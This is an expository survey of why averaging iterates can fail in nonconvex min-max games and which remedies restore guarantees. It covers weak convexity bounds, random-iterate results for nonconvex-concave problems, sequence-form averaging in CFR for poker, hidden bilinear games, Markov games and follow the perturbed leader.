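Papers that explain why averaging stops working usually attribute the failure to Jensen's inequality, which no longer applies without convexity. Daskalakis and colleagues do so, as do Lei, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) in *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning*, who write that averaging "does not give much guarantees" for typical GAN payoffs. In *Last-iterate convergence rates for min-max optimization*, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) use the failure of averaging to motivate guarantees for the last iterate, but don't identify the step that fails. An appendix to *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) adds that players who start near an equilibrium can move away from it, and that without convexity there is no reason to expect their average to return.

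The failure of Jensen's inequality does not fully explain why averaging fails. In the drift to (1, 1), the strategies settle down and Jensen's inequality for x fails by only 0.005, but the average is still almost as bad as a pair can be. Checking only that the strategies have stopped moving is therefore not enough to show that averaging is safe.

According to these papers, the guarantee is missing, which is a weaker claim than that averages do badly. Golowich and colleagues left open whether averaging has a provable benefit in nonconvex-nonconcave games.

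### Measuring the damage

The amount lost at each step depends on how far f is from being convex. The payoff f is ρ-weakly convex in x if f(x, y) + (ρ/2)‖x‖² is convex in x for every y. If f is twice differentiable, ρ can be the size of its most negative curvature in x. If the gradient of f changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved, ρ = ℓ works.

Apply Jensen's inequality to the convex function f(x, v) + (ρ/2)‖x‖²:

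    f(x̄, v) + (ρ/2)‖x̄‖²  ≤  (1/T) Σ f(xₜ, v)  +  (ρ/2)(1/T) Σ ‖xₜ‖²

The mean of the squared lengths minus the squared length of the mean is the variance of the iterates, that is, their mean squared distance from x̄. Moving the quadratic terms to one side gives

    f(x̄, v)  ≤  (1/T) Σ f(xₜ, v)  +  (ρ/2) · variance of the xₜ

So the value of f at the average of x's strategies exceeds the average of f over those strategies by at most ρ/2 times their variance. In the alternating sequence, f + x² = 2xy − y² is linear in x, so ρ = 2. The iterates 1 and −1 have variance 1, so the bound is 1, which equals the actual difference. For (x² − 1)², the smallest possible ρ is 4, and the bound for the same iterates is 2, although the actual difference is only 1. The bound is exact when adding the quadratic makes the payoff linear in x, and loose when some curvature remains.

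The variance adds up over all coordinates, so it can be large for neural networks. If a million weights each vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total variance is 100, and with ρ = 2 the bound allows averaging to increase the loss by up to 100. The increase in a real network may be far smaller, but this bound would not show it.

Some payoffs have no finite ρ. The function −|x| has a downward kink at 0 that adding a multiple of x² does not remove. For iterates at δ and −δ, the payoff at the average exceeds the average payoff by δ, while the variance is only δ², so for small δ the gap is far larger than any fixed multiple of the variance. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output the larger of their input and zero, can have kinks like this.

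The same ρ measures the damage to step 2. The function ℓ(x) + (ρ/2)‖x − xₜ‖², where ℓ is player x's loss in round t, is convex and has the same gradient at xₜ as ℓ. Its tangent at xₜ lies below its graph, so

    ℓ(xₜ) − ℓ(u)  ≤  gₜ·(xₜ − u)  +  (ρ/2)‖xₜ − u‖²

The regret against u can exceed the linearised regret by up to ρ/2 times the summed squared distances to u. In the drift to (1, 1), with u = −1 and ρ = 2, the squared distances sum to 394.55 and the linearised regret is −18.5. The regret is exactly the total of these two, 376.05.

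Now put the pieces together for a payoff that is ρ-weakly convex in x and concave in y. The mean squared distance from the iterates to u is their variance plus the squared distance from x̄ to u. So, for all comparison strategies u and v,

    f(x̄, v) − f(u, ȳ)  ≤  (sum of linearised regrets)/T  +  ρ · variance of the xₜ  +  (ρ/2)‖x̄ − u‖²

In the alternating sequence, with u = 1 and v = 0, the three terms are −2, 2 and 1, which add up to the duality gap of 1.

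The linearised regrets divided by T shrink as T grows, provided that the step size shrinks suitably. The variance vanishes if x's strategies converge. But the last term depends only on how far u is from the average, so neither more rounds nor more averaging reduces it. If the other terms are close to zero, x gains at most about ρδ²/2 by moving a distance δ from the average, so the average is safe against small deviations by x but not against large ones. At (1, 1), x gains exactly δ² by moving δ. This is harmless for small δ, but y loses the full 4 when δ = 2.

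Daskalakis and colleagues use a similar local guarantee, in which neither player gains more than ε by moving at most δ. Pairs of strategies that satisfy it always exist if ε is at least Λδ²/2, where Λ is the smoothness constant of the payoff.

### What remains when player y's side is concave

In many applications only one side is nonconvex. Player x may choose the weights of a network while player y chooses how much weight to give each group in the data, and the payoff is then linear in y. Such a payoff is nonconvex-concave. The usual aim is no longer an equilibrium but a good strategy for x against a perfect reply, measured by

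    Φ(x)  =  max over y of f(x, y)

Minimizing Φ(x) = max_y f(x, y) is a sensible aim when y moves second. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2020) gives the example of training a classifier to withstand attacks, where the user needs the classifier but not the attack. Concavity in y lets gradient ascent find a near-perfect reply to any x, but Φ can still be nonconvex in x. Since finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is NP-hard in general, the guarantees are for stationary points of Φ, where its slope is close to zero.

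Even stationary points need a careful definition, because Φ can have kinks. For f(x, y) = xy with y between −1 and 1, Φ(x) = |x|. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so a point very close to the minimum would not count as nearly stationary. Lin and colleagues therefore use the slope of a smoothed version of Φ, its Moreau envelope:

    smoothed Φ(x)  =  min over w of  Φ(w) + ℓ‖w − x‖²

where ℓ is the smoothness of f. In the example ℓ = 1, and near 0 the smoothed function is x², with slope 2x. A point is ε-stationary if this slope is at most ε, which here means that |x| is at most ε/2. In general, an ε-stationary point lies within ε/(2ℓ) of a point where Φ itself has a slope of at most ε.

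### Why the guarantee covers a random iterate

Lin and colleagues study gradient descent-ascent with a much smaller step size for x than for y, so that y has time to adapt. They prove that if f is smooth, has bounded slope in x and is concave in y, and Y is bounded, the algorithm finds an ε-stationary point of Φ in O(ε⁻⁶) gradient evaluations, or O(ε⁻⁸) if the gradients are noisy.

The algorithm returns neither the last iterate nor the average. It draws one of x₁, …, x_T at random, with equal probabilities, and returns that one. The proof shows why. Leaving out constants, it bounds the mean over the rounds of the squared slope of the smoothed Φ by

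    (total decrease of the smoothed Φ)/(ηₓT)  +  ℓ · (mean shortfall of y)  +  ηₓℓL²

Here ηₓ is x's step size, L bounds the slope of f in x, and y's shortfall in round t, Φ(xₜ) − f(xₜ, yₜ), is how much worse yₜ does than a best response to xₜ.

To bound the shortfall, Lin and colleagues apply steps 1 and 2 of the averaging proof to player y, whose side is still concave. Because y's best reply can jump when x moves slightly, they split the rounds into blocks of B and compare y with the best reply to the first x in its block. Summing the distances as in step 1 gives a shortfall of order ℓD²/B per round, where D is the diameter of Y, and x's movement within the block adds at most about ηₓL²B. The best choice of B makes the total about LD√(ℓηₓ). Bringing ℓ times this total down to ε² requires ηₓ of order ε⁴, and making the first term equally small then takes about ε⁻⁶ rounds.

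The proof averages squared slopes, one number per round, and never averages x's strategies, so it does not need Jensen's inequality in x. If the mean of the squared slopes is small, a randomly drawn iterate has a small squared slope in expectation, and at least one iterate has a squared slope no larger than the mean. The slope at the average strategy can still be large. For Φ(x) = (x² − 1)², the strategies 1, 1 and −1 are all global minima, but their average is 1/3, where the slope is about −1.19.

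Lin and colleagues also note that the guarantee does not cover the last iterate and covers only x, so y may still be changing a lot when x is nearly stationary. The result is therefore compatible with gradient descent-ascent diverging, which can happen even in convex-concave games. For those games, they suggest running the algorithm twice instead of averaging, once with the smaller step size for x and once with the smaller step size for y, then combining the x from the first run with the y from the second.

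Citations can blur the distinction between these outputs. Daskalakis and colleagues credit Lin and colleagues, among others, with algorithms whose average iterates converge to equilibrium when only one player's side is convex. But Lin and colleagues' theorem is about a random iterate and stationary points of Φ. An equilibrium may not even exist in this setting; for example, −(x − y)² has none.

That game also shows how weak a guarantee on Φ can be. Player y can always copy x, so Φ(x) = 0 for every x, and every strategy of player x is stationary and even optimal. The drift to (1, 1) therefore satisfies the guarantee exactly, although the duality gap there is 4, the largest in the game. Playing x = 1 is as good as any other strategy if x has to commit first, but it is a poor choice if both players move at once and the opponent expects it.

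### Faster algorithms and matching lower bounds

Later work has improved the rates and settled how good they can be, but the guarantees are still for sampled or best iterates.

*Tight Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods For Nonconvex Minimax Problems* (Mahdavinia, Deng and colleagues, 2022) proves the same ε⁻⁶ and ε⁻⁸ rates for extragradient and for optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which corrects each step using the change in the gradient since the previous round. It also shows that the ε⁻⁶ rate cannot be improved with the usual step sizes. These algorithms, too, return a random iterate. The paper writes it as x̄, which usually stands for an average, so a reader who skips the pseudocode could think the theorem is about averaging.

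Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, extended their analysis to payoffs with kinks, provided f is weakly convex in x and has bounded slopes. In this case, the number of evaluations with exact gradients grows as ε⁻⁸. They noted that more complicated algorithms that solve a subproblem in every round already needed only about ε⁻³ evaluations for smooth payoffs, and that nobody had proved a lower bound.

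Two papers from September 2026 proved lower bounds on the number of gradients needed. One of them, *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026), shows that about ε⁻³ exact gradients or ε⁻⁶ noisy ones are necessary. These bounds apply to algorithms that leave a coordinate at zero until some gradient has a nonzero entry there. In the paper's hard example, each coordinate of x can become nonzero only after information has passed through a whole block of y's coordinates. Minimising a smooth nonconvex function without an opponent takes about ε⁻² gradients, and the extra steps through y raise this to ε⁻³.

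*A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) proved the same ε⁻³ lower bound for exact gradients and gave an algorithm that attains it with at most three gradients per round. The algorithm adds a penalty (r/2)‖x − z‖² to the payoff, with r larger than the payoff's smoothness. As in the bound on averaging, the added quadratic cancels the negative curvature, so the penalised game is convex-concave. The algorithm follows the equilibrium of the penalised game while slowly moving the centre z. To find a stationary point of Φ, it returns a random iterate. To find a first-order stationary point of the game, which involves both players' strategies, it returns the best iterate, and about ε⁻⁵ᐟ² gradients are enough.

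The table gives the orders of growth for smooth nonconvex-concave payoffs, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Result | What it covers | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent with two step sizes (Lin and colleagues) | Random iterate, stationary for Φ | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁸ |
| Extragradient and optimistic versions (Mahdavinia and colleagues) | Random iterate, stationary for Φ | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁸ |
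| Moving-centre method (Zhang and colleagues) | Random iterate, stationary for Φ | ε⁻³ | not covered |
| Moving-centre method (Zhang and colleagues) | Best iterate, stationary for the game | ε⁻⁵ᐟ² | not covered |
| Lower bound (Wu and colleagues) | Any output, stationary for Φ | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁶ |

With ε = 0.1, these rates range from about 300 gradients for ε⁻⁵ᐟ² to 100 million for ε⁻⁸.

These arguments don't need full concavity in y. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* replaces it with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared norm of the gradient in y to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current payoff and its maximum over y. A nonconcave payoff can satisfy this condition, but it can't have flat spots away from the maximum, so gradient ascent still finds a best reply. Taking several ascent steps for each descent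 step produces an approximate first-order stationary point of the game in about ε⁻² rounds, though the theorem again guarantees only that one of the iterates is such a point.

Under the same condition, Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, proved that when each player takes one step per round, y's step size has to be larger than x's by a factor of order κ². Here κ is the smoothness of f divided by the constant μ in the condition, so a large κ means that y learns slowly. With a smaller ratio of step sizes, the algorithm can fail to find a stationary point at all, even with exact gradients.

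## Looking for coordinates in which the payoff is convex-concave

Whether a payoff is convex depends on how the players write down their strategies. Suppose a player has two actions and a network that outputs a logit a, which gives the first action probability σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The player chooses the first action with probability 0.9 in half of the rounds and 0.3 in the other half, so the mean probability is 0.6. The corresponding logits are 2.20 and −0.85, and their mean, 0.675, gives a probability of about 0.66.

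In a game with a payoff matrix, the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so the averaging theorem covers 0.6, which comes from averaging probabilities. The theorem does not cover 0.66, which comes from averaging logits, because the payoff depends on the logits through σ, which is convex for negative logits and concave for positive ones.

Regret, the duality gap and the equilibria are defined only by comparing payoffs, so they are the same in any coordinates. The average depends on the coordinates because it adds up strategies, and the linearised regret does because it uses slopes. A change of coordinates therefore makes the proof work only if the payoff is convex-concave in the new coordinates, so that Jensen's inequality covers the average taken there, and the algorithm has small regret. Step 2 no longer guarantees small regret if the gradient steps are still taken in the old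 coordinates.

### Games with several decisions, such as poker

In a small game of hide-and-seek, player x either hides at home or goes out, and once out hides on the left or on the right. Player y searches one of the three places without having seen anything. The payoff is the probability that y finds x. Let c be x's probability of going out and s the probability of choosing left once out, and let y search the three places with probabilities h, l and r. Then

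    f  =  (1 − c)·h  +  c·s·l  +  c·(1 − s)·r

This expression is linear in c for fixed s and linear in s for fixed c. But unless l = r, the product c·s makes it neither convex nor concave in (c, s) jointly. At the equilibrium each player gives each place probability 1/3, so c = 2/3 and s = 1/2.

Suppose x spends half of the rounds on each of the first two strategies in this table.

| | Goes out (c) | Left, once out (s) | Home | Left | Right |
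|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Strategy 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Plain average of c and s | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Average weighted by reach | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Over the two strategies, x hides in each place a third of the time. The plain average of c and s doesn't preserve this. It puts x on the right with probability 4/9, and y can exploit that by always searching there. The error comes from strategy 2, which never goes left once out but rarely goes out at all, so its s = 0 should count for less. The correct weight for each round is the probability that x reaches the decision in that round:

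    average s  =  (sum of cₜ·sₜ) / (sum of cₜ)  =  (1 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 0) / (1 + 1/3)  =  1/2

This formula averages in other coordinates, called the sequence form. For every sequence of a player's own actions, the sequence form records the product of the probabilities of those actions. In the example the three numbers are c, c·s and c·(1 − s), and f is linear in them. *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* gives the general constraint that the numbers for the actions at a decision sum to the number for reaching that decision. Here that means c·s + c·(1 − s) = c. These constraints are linear, so the allowed set is convex and the mean of several sequence forms is also valid. To play the mean, the player divides the number for each action by the number for reaching the decision, which gives the weighted formula above.

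The mean in sequence form has the same expected payoff as the mixture of iterates against every opponent, because the payoff is linear in these coordinates. The size of the sequence form also grows only in proportion to the number of game states, unlike the list of complete plans. The sequence form requires perfect recall, meaning that players remember their own earlier actions and what they knew at the time. Otherwise one decision could follow several sequences of the player's own actions, and no single product would describe the probability of reaching it.

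### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Averaging in the sequence form fixes step 4. The standard way to keep regret small in such games is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which places a separate learner at each decision. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*.

In hide-and-seek, let Vₜ = sₜ·lₜ + (1 − sₜ)·rₜ be the probability that y finds x in round t if x goes out. Give the learner at the first decision the loss (1 − c)·hₜ + c·Vₜ, and the learner at the second decision the loss s·lₜ + (1 − s)·rₜ. For any comparison strategy (c\*, s\*), adding and subtracting c\*·Vₜ in each round gives

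    total regret  =  regret at the first decision  +  c* × regret at the second decision

Each learner's loss is linear in its own probability, so the tangent inequality of step 2 holds with equality. If both learners have small regret, x has small regret in the whole game, even though the payoff is not convex in (c, s). Zinkevich and colleagues prove the general version, that total regret is at most the sum of the positive parts of the regrets at all the decisions.

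In larger games, a learner's loss in each round is weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to its decision if the player tried to get there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this weight keeps the learner updating even at decisions the player itself rarely reaches. The average strategy must instead be weighted by the player's own probability of reaching the decision. It is easy to swap the two weights by mistake when programming, and the theorem does not cover the resulting strategy.

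The usual learner is regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to its accumulated regret, ignoring negative regrets. After T rounds, a player's regret per round is at most ΔN√A/√T, where Δ is the range of payoffs, N the number of decisions and A the largest number of actions at any of them. Zinkevich and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas Hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and just under 10¹⁸ game states. They grouped similar hands together, which left 1.65 × 10¹² states, and ran two billion rounds in under 14 days on four processors. A perfect opponent within the simplified game could win 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the average strategy, compared with 750 thousandths from a player who always folds. This figure does not cover opponents who exploit the grouping of hands.

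### How fast the reach-weighted average converges

CFR's 1/√T rate holds in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many states and perfect recall. Later versions are meant to reach 1/T. Predictive regret matching⁺ uses the last payoffs as a prediction of the next ones and resets negative regrets to zero. It is very fast in practice, but on one game with three actions per player it converges no faster than 1/√T. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) traces this slow convergence to the algorithm's step sizes. The length of the vector of accumulated regrets acts as the inverse of the step size, and because the vector can shrink, the steps can grow. The paper shifts the prediction so that the length never decreases, and proves that the mean of the sequence forms then converges at a rate of 1/T.

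Their theorem for games with several decisions assumes an equilibrium with full reach, in which each player's own actions lead to each of that player's decisions with positive probability. Hide-and-seek has one, since x goes out with probability 2/3. A game in which one move is always a mistake may not have one, because equilibrium play never reaches the decisions after that move. The constant in the 1/T bound also grows as the smallest of these probabilities shrinks.

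The method evaluates the payoffs twice per round. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (Sullins and Kash, 2026) removes the second evaluation, and its proof also covers players who update in turn. Updating in turn usually works better in practice, but it adds the term described earlier to the bound. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) handles this term by comparing each strategy with the opponent's strategies both before and after the update, and proves a 1/T rate for a version that halves the prediction.

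| Method | Rate of the average | Where the proof applies |
|---|---|---|
| CFR (Zinkevich and colleagues) | 1/√T | Any finite game with perfect recall |
| Non-shrinking regrets, two evaluations per round (Zhang and colleagues) | 1/T | Games with a full-reach equilibrium |
| Non-shrinking regrets, one evaluation per round (Sullins and Kash) | 1/T | Games with a full-reach equilibrium |
| Half prediction, players update in turn (Nguyen and colleagues) | 1/T | Games with a payoff matrix |

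Weighting all rounds equally is rarely the best choice. CFR⁺, a widely used variant, multiplies the reach weight in round t by t, according to *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues compared averages on 15 benchmark games, including versions of poker and Battleship. The last iterate and an average concentrated on late rounds usually beat the equal-weight average by a wide margin. One of the strongest methods in practice, predictive regret matching⁺ with players updating in turn, still has no proof that its average converges, even in matrix games. Obscuro, the first program to reach a superhuman level in Fog of War chess, a variant with hidden pieces, uses this method as its equilibrium solver.

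### Hidden bilinear games

A neural network also separates a player's choice, its weights, from its behaviour, its outputs. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) study the simplest games of this kind in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*. Player x chooses weights θ, player y chooses weights φ, and the payoff is

    f(θ, φ)  =  F(θ)ᵀ U G(φ)

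where F and G are smooth functions and U is a payoff matrix. The payoff is linear in the outputs F(θ) and G(φ), so Jensen's inequality holds for averaged outputs. In the weights it can be neither convex nor concave.

With two actions per player, write F for the probability that x's weights give to its first action and G for the same probability for y. If the matrix game has a single equilibrium, (p, q), with both probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the payoff is v(F − p)(G − q) plus a constant, where v depends on U. Both players adjust their weights by gradient descent-ascent in continuous time, the limit of very small steps. Their outputs then follow

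    rate of change of F  =  −v · ‖∇F‖² · (G − q)
    rate of change of G  =   v · ‖∇G‖² · (F − p)

These would be the equations of the game xy, in which the strategies circle the equilibrium, except that the squared slopes distort the circle into a different closed loop. Flokas and colleagues find a quantity that stays constant along the path, like the energy of a pendulum. The outputs and the weights are therefore periodic and never reach the equilibrium unless they start there.

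The time averages of F and G do converge to p and q, and the average payoff converges to its equilibrium value. The theorem has these conditions:

- Each player has exactly two actions in the matrix game.
- The matrix game has a unique equilibrium, and both players use both actions in it.
- The players follow gradient descent-ascent in continuous time.
- The start is "safe". Neither player starts at a point where its output has zero slope, and by following the slope of its output up or down from its start, each player could reach its equilibrium probability.

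The proof extends the argument for xy, where the average of x was the net change in y divided by ηT. Each player's weights only move back and forth along one curve, so ‖∇F‖² depends only on the current value of F. If we divide the first equation by ‖∇F‖² and integrate over time, the left-hand side depends only on the starting and ending values of F, and it stays bounded because the trajectory is a closed loop. Up to the constant v, the average of G − q is this bounded quantity divided by the elapsed time, so it goes to zero.

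The theorem covers the average of the outputs but not the average of the weights. Suppose F is the sigmoid σ of a single weight and stays above 1/2 throughout the loop. Then σ is concave along the whole loop, so σ at the mean weight is strictly larger than p, however long the players train.

Real training takes discrete steps. For sigmoid outputs, Flokas and colleagues prove that the energy then never decreases, so the outputs cannot converge to the equilibrium unless they start there. They don't prove an averaging theorem for discrete steps. Over any fixed stretch of continuous time, small enough steps follow the loop closely, so the averages are close to those in continuous time. But the theorem does not specify how small the steps must be.

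For games with more than two actions, Flokas and colleagues assume that each output has its own weights. For sigmoid outputs they prove Poincaré recurrence, meaning that from almost every starting point the weights return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. They do not extend the averaging theorem to this case. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) makes gradient descent ascent converge in a hidden game of rock-paper-scissors by adding penalties centred at the game's equilibrium, but this requires knowing the equilibrium in advance.

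### When averaging the outputs does not help

From an unsafe starting point, the players can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium of the matrix game. Flokas and colleagues construct games where this happens for a set of starting points with positive volume. The players can also settle at such a point when they take discrete steps.

Suppose v = 1, p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, and player x's weights start on a hill of F whose top is 0.4. Since F stays below 0.6, G falls towards 0. Once G is below 0.5, F climbs to the top of its hill and stops there because the slope is zero. The payoff approaches (0.4 − 0.6)(0 − 0.5) = 0.1. If other weights would give F = 1, x could have had a payoff of (1 − 0.6)(0 − 0.5) = −0.2, so x's regret tends to 0.3 per round. The average outputs also converge to (F, G) = (0.4, 0), where the duality gap is 0.3.

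This loss comes from step 2, because a gradient step on the weights is not a gradient step on the outputs. With a single weight θ, the step changes the output by F′(θ)² times as much, to first order, as online gradient descent on the output would, and this factor is zero at a local maximum of F. Jensen's inequality causes none of the loss, since the payoff is linear in the outputs.

One remedy is to divide the weight's gradient by F′(θ)². To first order, the output then moves as it would under online gradient descent applied to it directly. *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023) develops a correction of this kind, called preconditioning, for players with many weights. It proves that an averaged version of the process converges at a rate of 1/√t if the payoff's slopes are bounded and the hidden game is monotone, a class that includes convex-concave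 zero-sum games. The correction breaks down where F′(θ) is close to zero. With many weights and outputs, the same problem arises where no small change to the weights can change some combination of the outputs.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis call this rank collapse, and note that it often happens in real networks during training. Their 2025 theorem rules it out for two-layer networks when the hidden payoff is a strongly convex term in x's outputs, plus a term linear in each player's outputs, minus a strongly convex term in y's outputs. The players update in turn, starting from weights drawn from a suitable normal distribution. If the networks are wide enough, the weights stay close to their starting values, so the outputs remain adjustable in every direction. With high probability, the weights then reach an approximate equilibrium without averaging, in a number of rounds that grows only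 with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

The required width grows as n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the input. With 1,000 examples of dimension 100, that is ten million hidden units, ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor for the strength of the convexity. Comparable results for minimising a loss without an opponent need a width that grows only in proportion to n. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes rectified linear units but allows smooth approximations to them. It does not cover purely bilinear hidden payoffs, where the strongly convex terms are missing and the strategies can cycle.

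### Markov games

In each round of a Markov game, both players choose an action, and the payoff and the next state depend on the current state and both actions. A player's policy gives action probabilities for each state, regardless of how play got there. The expected total payoff is generally not convex-concave in the policies.

A game with one state is enough to show this. In each round, player x stays with probability c ≤ 0.9 and otherwise leaves, ending the game. Suppose x wants to minimize the payoff and, against some fixed policy of y, each stay lowers it by 1. The expected number of stays is c + c² + c³ + … = c/(1 − c), so the payoff is −c/(1 − c), which is concave in c. The policies c = 0.5 and c = 0.9 give 1 and 9 expected stays, or 5 on average, but their average, c = 0.7, gives only about 2.33.

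Because only x decides when this game ends, the expected number of stays is a suitable coordinate, and the payoff is linear in it. A mean of 5 stays corresponds to c = 5/6. More generally, if one player alone controls how the state changes, the payoff is linear in the expected number of times that player takes each action in each state. When these counts are fixed, the payoff is also linear in the other player's policy.

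This stops working when both players influence the next state. Suppose play continues only if x and y both stay, with probabilities c and g. The expected number of stays is then

    c·g + c²·g² + c³·g³ + …

The payoff is linear in the list (c, c², c³, …), which is the sequence form of the game written out as a tree. The mean of the lists for c = 0.5 and c = 0.9 begins 0.7, 0.53, 0.427. To play it, x stays with probability 0.70 in the first round, 0.76 in the second and 0.81 in the third, approaching 0.9. This strategy is valid, but it depends on the round as well as the state. No single value of c can replace it. For example, c = 5/6 gives the same payoff against g = 1, but against g = 0.5 it gives 0.71 stays on average instead of 0.58. A policy that depends only on the state ignores the player's past actions, so it lacks the perfect recall that the sequence form needs. Restoring perfect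 recall means storing a strategy for every possible history, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of play.

The usual replacement is to solve the game state by state, a method that goes back to Lloyd Shapley's work on these games in 1953. Start with an estimate of the value of each state. In every state s, build a payoff matrix from these estimates:

    Q(a, b)  =  payoff of actions a and b in s  +  γ × (expected value of the next state)

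The factor γ < 1 discounts later payoffs. The game with matrix Q is linear in each player's action probabilities, so two no-regret learners can solve it by averaging their probabilities. The equilibrium payoff becomes the new estimate for s, and the process repeats. Each pass over the states multiplies the error in the estimates by at most γ. If the learners find each equilibrium payoff only to within ε, the error settles at no more than ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for γ = 0.99.

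Averaging therefore still works within each state as long as the matrix stays fixed. Averaging over a run while the estimates also change is riskier, because the early strategies were responses to payoffs that no longer apply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts computing an equilibrium at each step with CFR, whose average over the whole run converges.

### A test for a new game

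Three questions show whether a change of coordinates makes averaging safe in a given game.

1. **Is there a description of the strategies in which the payoff is convex-concave?** Good candidates are action probabilities, products of a player's own probabilities along a path, and network outputs. To check a candidate for x, fix y, take two strategies of x, and compare the payoff at their mean with the mean of their payoffs. If the first is larger, the candidate fails. Passing many such checks does not prove convexity.
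2. **Can the player play the mean?** The mean of two sequence forms is always a valid strategy. The mean of two networks' outputs may be something that no single network of that size produces.
3. **Is the regret small?** Regret is the same in all coordinates, so it can be estimated after a run by looking for a fixed strategy that would have done better. For a network this search is itself a nonconvex problem, so it can show that the regret is large but not that it is small.

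The GAN payoff from the first section is concave in the discriminator's outputs and linear in the distribution of artificial items, so the answer to the first question is yes. On the second question, the discriminator can average the outputs of all its saved versions. The generator can average its distributions by picking one of its saved versions at random for each item, whereas averaging the pictures themselves would produce blurred faces. On the third question, there is no general guarantee, because gradient steps on the weights can get stuck, as in the example with the hill. Steps 3 and 4 still hold, so the two regrets bound the duality gap of the averaged pair, even if they are large.

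## Keeping the mixture of iterates instead of their mean

Any player in any game can play the mixture of its iterates. A GAN's generator, for example, does this when it picks one of its saved versions at random to generate each item. The proof then doesn't need Jensen's inequality, which is one of the two steps that require convexity.

### The proof without its last step

A mixed equilibrium is an equilibrium in mixed strategies, P for player x and Q for player y. The duality gap carries over if we replace payoffs by their means:

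    gap(P, Q)  =  max over v of (mean of f(x, v), x drawn from P)  −  min over u of (mean of f(u, y), y drawn from Q)

Let P and Q be the two mixtures of iterates. The means are then (1/T) Σ f(xₜ, v) and (1/T) Σ f(u, yₜ), which are the sums that remain in step 3 after the received payoffs cancel. Therefore

    gap(P, Q)  =  (regret of x + regret of y) / T

This equality holds whatever the curvature of f. In a game with a payoff matrix, the mean and the mixture are the same strategy, so the formula for such games is a special case.

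Keeping the mixture repairs step 4 but not step 2, as the two sequences used earlier for −(x − y)² show. When x alternates between 1 and −1 and y stays at 0, both regrets are zero, so the mixture is an exact mixed equilibrium, although the average has a gap of 1. When gradient descent-ascent drifts to (1, 1), the mixture of the 100 rounds has a gap of about 3.77, slightly worse than the average's 3.74.

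The "average" of the iterates can refer to their mean or to their mixture. Suggala and Netrapalli (2020), in *Follow the Perturbed Leader*, define a solution as a pair of distributions and then write that the average of the iterates converges to such a pair. For a nonconvex payoff, this has to mean the mixture, which is the average of the iterates when each is treated as a distribution concentrated on one point.

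### No deterministic rule has low regret

Without convexity, online gradient descent and every other deterministic rule for picking a strategy can have large regret. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019) state this as a proposition in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, and a small example proves it.

Let the strategies lie between −1 and 1. An opponent who knows the player's rule can predict xₜ and choose the loss max(0, 1 − |x − xₜ|), a tent with its peak at xₜ. The player then loses 1 in every round. The losses at −1 and 1 add up to at most 1 per round, because the loss can be positive at only one of them. Over T rounds, one of these two points therefore has a total loss of at most T/2, so the regret is at least T/2. A convex loss cannot have this shape, because at one of the two ends it must be at least as high as at xₜ.

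### Follow the perturbed leader

The standard remedy is an algorithm called follow the perturbed leader. In each round, the player finds the strategy that would have been best against all past losses plus a random linear term:

    xₜ  =  the x that minimises  ℓ₁(x) + … + ℓₜ₋₁(x) − σₜ·x

The player draws every coordinate of σₜ from an exponential distribution with mean 1/η. Without this noise, the player would always pick the best strategy so far, which can give regret proportional to T. Because one more loss is small compared with the noise, the distribution of xₜ hardly changes from one round to the next. Suggala and Netrapalli bound the total regret by the distance the choices are expected to move between rounds, times the steepness of the losses, plus a term for the noise. More noise reduces the first term and increases the second.

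The minimisation itself is the job of an optimisation oracle, an assumed subroutine that returns a strategy whose perturbed total loss is within α of the smallest possible. The full theorem also allows an error that grows with the size of the noise. For d-dimensional strategies, let D be the widest range of any coordinate, and let L bound the slope of the loss in every coordinate. Suggala and Netrapalli proved that, up to a constant factor,

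    expected regret per round  ≤  η·d²·D·L²  +  d·D/(η·T)  +  α

With η = 1/(L√(dT)), the first two terms are equal and add up to 2·d^(3/2)·D·L/√T. The 1/√T rate matches that of online gradient descent on convex losses, and no algorithm can improve on it. An earlier analysis of the same algorithm gave only T^(−1/3).

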